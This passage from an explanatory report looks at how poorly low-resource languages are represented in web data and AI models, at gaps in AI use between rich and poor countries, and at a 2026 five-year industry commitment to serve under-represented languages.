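The World Bank's August 2026 analysis *How well does AI speak your language?* compares the number of speakers of each language with the number of web addresses in it. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses. Languages of rich countries are also well represented, while languages spoken mainly in low- and middle-income countries have few web addresses, even those with hundreds of millions of speakers. The World Bank concludes that models are often inaccurate in the places where information is hardest to get.

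The analysis measures how much text is available and does not test any model. Web text is a reasonable stand-in for pretraining data, which the experiments on script and distance suggest is the most important factor. But the analysis counts web addresses, so a one-line page counts as much as a long book, and developers can translate text or collect more of it. Fable 5.2's results in Swahili suggest that a leading model can now answer knowledge questions well in a language with a small share of the web. The shortage of text probably most disadvantages people who depend on small or free models.

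Language is only one barrier to using these models; cost and a lack of digital skills are others. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) reports that in May 2025 internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT about 50 times as often as those in low-income countries. In the poorest countries, a mobile package with 5 gigabytes of data costs more than 15% of an average person's budget, and fewer than 5% of people had basic digital skills in 2023.

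### A five-year commitment

On 21 September 2026, 60 organisations and individuals announced a shared five-year goal of enabling an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages current models under-represent to use AI "in their own language and voice". The signatories listed in the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and the OpenAI Foundation. They also include the World Bank Group, a ministry in Senegal, and African and Indian research groups such as Masakhane and AI4Bharat. Meta, Alibaba and Cohere, whose Llama, Qwen and Aya models are used in much of the research on transfer, are not listed.

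The signatories plan to build open language data, turn it into working tools, create benchmarks, and protect privacy and consent. The emphasis on voice matters for people who find typing difficult, and none of the tests above covers speech.

The commitment in the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* is a statement of intent and has produced no results yet. Each signatory will contribute its own resources, and the group plans to work out its structure and governance over the coming year. The commitment includes no list of languages, budget or target score. The partners promise to report on their progress, but they don't commit to publishing which languages are in their models' tuning data.
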